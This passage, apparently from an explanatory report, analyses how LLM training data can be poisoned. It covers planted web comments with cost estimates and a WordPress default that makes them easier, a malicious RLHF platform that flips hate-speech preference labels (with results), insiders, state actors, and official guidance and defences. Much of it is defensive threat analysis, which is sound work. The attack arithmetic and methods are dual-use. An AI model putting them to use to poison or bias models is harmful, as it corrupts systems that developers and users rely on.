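For comments on other people's pages, there is an estimate of volume but no price. With the 0.13% success rate in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, getting 250 documents into a training set takes attempts on

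$$\frac{250}{0.0013}\approx 190{,}000$$

randomly chosen pages. The researchers give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which allows for a lower success rate. A script that spent ten seconds on each page would get through 190,000 in about 22 days on one computer, and faster if it skipped pages without comment sections.

WordPress, a common system for running websites, accounted for 85.2% of the pages with comments. On local copies with default settings, which allowed anonymous comments, the researchers could post automatically without logging in. An attacker could reach most of these pages by writing for one system, but one change to WordPress's defaults could also block much of the attack. Because the researchers didn't post on live sites, they couldn't measure how often existing bot defences would have stopped automated comments.

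The 250-document estimate also applies to producing gibberish rather than a useful bias. If a useful bias needed 2,500 comments to survive, the number of pages would rise to 1.9 million.

Marketers who want sales this quarter have another reason to target search rather than training data. A page that a chatbot finds by searching can change the chatbot's answers within a day, and the marketer can check whether it worked. Poisoned pretraining text may take months to have an effect, if it has any, and the marketer may never learn whether it caused the result. Pages written for search may also end up in the training data without the marketer trying to put them there.

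### Uploaded datasets and training platforms

People who upload datasets control every word of their examples and pay almost nothing to publish them, but they must get a developer to choose their dataset over thousands of others. The NSA and its partners advise developers to ask suppliers for a formal certificate that their data contains no known compromised material. An honest supplier could sign one without knowing that someone upstream had poisoned the data, and a malicious supplier could lie. A certificate would still give the developer someone to hold responsible.

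Customers bring their own data to training platforms, so the operators don't need anyone to adopt theirs. Many developers use ready-made software for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and one open-source library, TRL, had more than 8 million downloads by early 2025. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* simulated a malicious platform whose customer wanted to reduce hate speech.

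The platform ran a small classifier over the customer's 6,192 preference pairs, which came from Anthropic's public data. The classifier marked about 1,550 of them (25%) as containing hate speech. The platform then flipped the labels on some or all of these pairs and trained a reward model on the altered dataset. The table gives the accuracy of two small reward models on a standard test set.

| Share of hate-speech pairs flipped | Share of all pairs flipped | DistilBERT | GPT-2 small |
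|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 6.25% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 18.75% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 25% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

A customer would probably not notice a drop of one or two points. The platform interferes only when it finds the target subject, so customers with unrelated data would see no change, and their good experiences would be poor evidence that the platform was safe.

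The researchers then used the reward models to train three versions of GPT-2, with 117 to 762 million weights, and scored their answers with the clean reward model. Flipping a quarter of the hate-speech pairs shifted the scores, and flipping all of the pairs generally moved the scores further towards the low end. The largest model was an exception, with scores closer to zero, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of poorer answers. They didn't test random flips or ask people to judge the answers. The experiment therefore shows that a platform can interfere with training on one subject, but not how much more hate speech a user would see.

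An attacker in this position could do more than flip labels. An operator who runs the training, for example, could alter the weights directly. Someone who tampers with open-source software that customers run on their own machines has to get malicious code past the people who maintain and read it. A classifier that searches for one political subject would be hard to explain if anyone found it.

### Insiders and states

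An employee of an AI developer may be able to see which data the next model will use, edit it after the filters have run, and test the result before release. The NSA and its partners therefore tell organisations to protect data against insiders from the moment they acquire it. They also recommend that organisations cryptographically sign the data for every later stage of training, including human feedback, and that whoever revises the data sign each revision.

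A signature would stop a manager from secretly changing an annotator's labels, but it wouldn't stop the annotator from submitting false ones, because it proves only who made a label. Signatures would help most after someone had found an attack, when the developer could remove everything the culprit had signed and retrain.

States can take several of these positions at once. A government could bribe annotators, run thousands of accounts and pressure an employee with family in the country. It could also place people at two data suppliers to add small amounts of poison at two stages of training, which worked better in experiments than adding the same total at one. It could wait years for the result, which few other attackers could do.

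Even a state with the resources to publish millions of articles can't easily tell which ones a developer kept or whether they changed the model. A spy inside the developer would be best placed to find out, but might be more valuable for stealing the weights than for biasing a chatbot slightly in the government's favor.

### How official bodies classify the threat

None of the main official documents ranks these attackers by likelihood. NIST's 2025 taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to the OECD's summary, it covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on predictive systems. For generative systems, it lists supply chain attacks, direct and indirect prompt injection (hiding instructions in a model's input), misuse, and the security of agents. Poisoned training data falls under supply chain attacks,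 a category that emphasizes where a developer got its data rather than what the attacker knew.

The NSA guidance comes closer to a ranking, at least for data. It treats web crawls as riskier than curated lists or sites such as Wikipedia, because nobody vets the pages and there is no trusted original to compare them with. It also says that nobody can yet prescribe exact methods for filtering data on this scale. Its intended readers are mainly organisations that use AI, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

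Some of its advice fits accidental errors better than deliberate attacks. One suggestion is to trust web content only when it appears on many sites. That would stop an attacker with one domain, but would favour a network that publishes the same false story on a hundred sites. Another is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison, but this didn't prevent the backdoors in the experiments that Souly and colleagues published five months later.

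The guidance also suggests that abrupt changes in a system's performance point to an attack, while gradual ones more likely come from data drift, meaning ordinary changes in what people feed into the system. But a group of voters who attacked patiently would also cause gradual changes, so their attack could be mistaken for drift.

### Is access the real barrier?

Experts disagree about how realistic these attacks are. The NSA and its partners stress that the known ways of poisoning web datasets are straightforward, so many people could try them. Sceptics answer that few of those people can get enough poison into the right data. Even Wu and colleagues, whose attacks worked very well in experiments, call practical exploitation an open research question.

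A calculation shows why low skill matters even when access is scarce. Suppose that one annotator in 100 would be willing to sabotage the data. In a team of 70, the chance that at least one is willing is

$$1-0.99^{70}\approx 50\%.$$

If the attack took expertise that only one willing annotator in 20 had, the chance would fall to about 3%. Even with no expertise required, the chance of finding four willing annotators by luck is only about 0.5%. The willingness rate is invented, and an organised attacker wouldn't rely on luck, but the example suggests that simple attacks by individuals deserve more attention than spontaneous conspiracies. A lone saboteur is much more likely when an attack requires little skill, but the need for a large budget still rules out most attempts at broad harm.

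Curation is a weaker barrier than it first appears, at least in the one pipeline that researchers have tested this way. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the filters kept only 5.5% of pages with planted comments, but only 7.2% of pages with ordinary ones, so they were mostly rejecting pages for reasons unrelated to the planted text. An attacker can also run the published filters on a text before posting it. A developer could do more to stop this attack by removing all comments when extracting a page's text, but would also lose any useful discussion in them.

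Keeping preference data private gives more protection, because outsiders can't search it for the most useful labels to flip, and many published attacks depend on that search. But secrecy doesn't protect against the annotators who produce the labels, and it prevents independent researchers from checking the data for poison.

A large dataset protects a model only against attacks that need to control a fixed share of the data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the 250-document figure undermines this defence, but notes that it doesn't prove so few documents could make a leading model steal data. That caution is reasonable, but the evidence also doesn't show that such an attack would need a fixed share.

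Repeated retraining can help either the developer or the attacker. If a developer collects new preference labels for each model, an attacker who works as an annotator has to get hired again and repeat the work. But a poisoned web page can stay in public archives for years and enter the training data of one model after another without further effort from the attacker.
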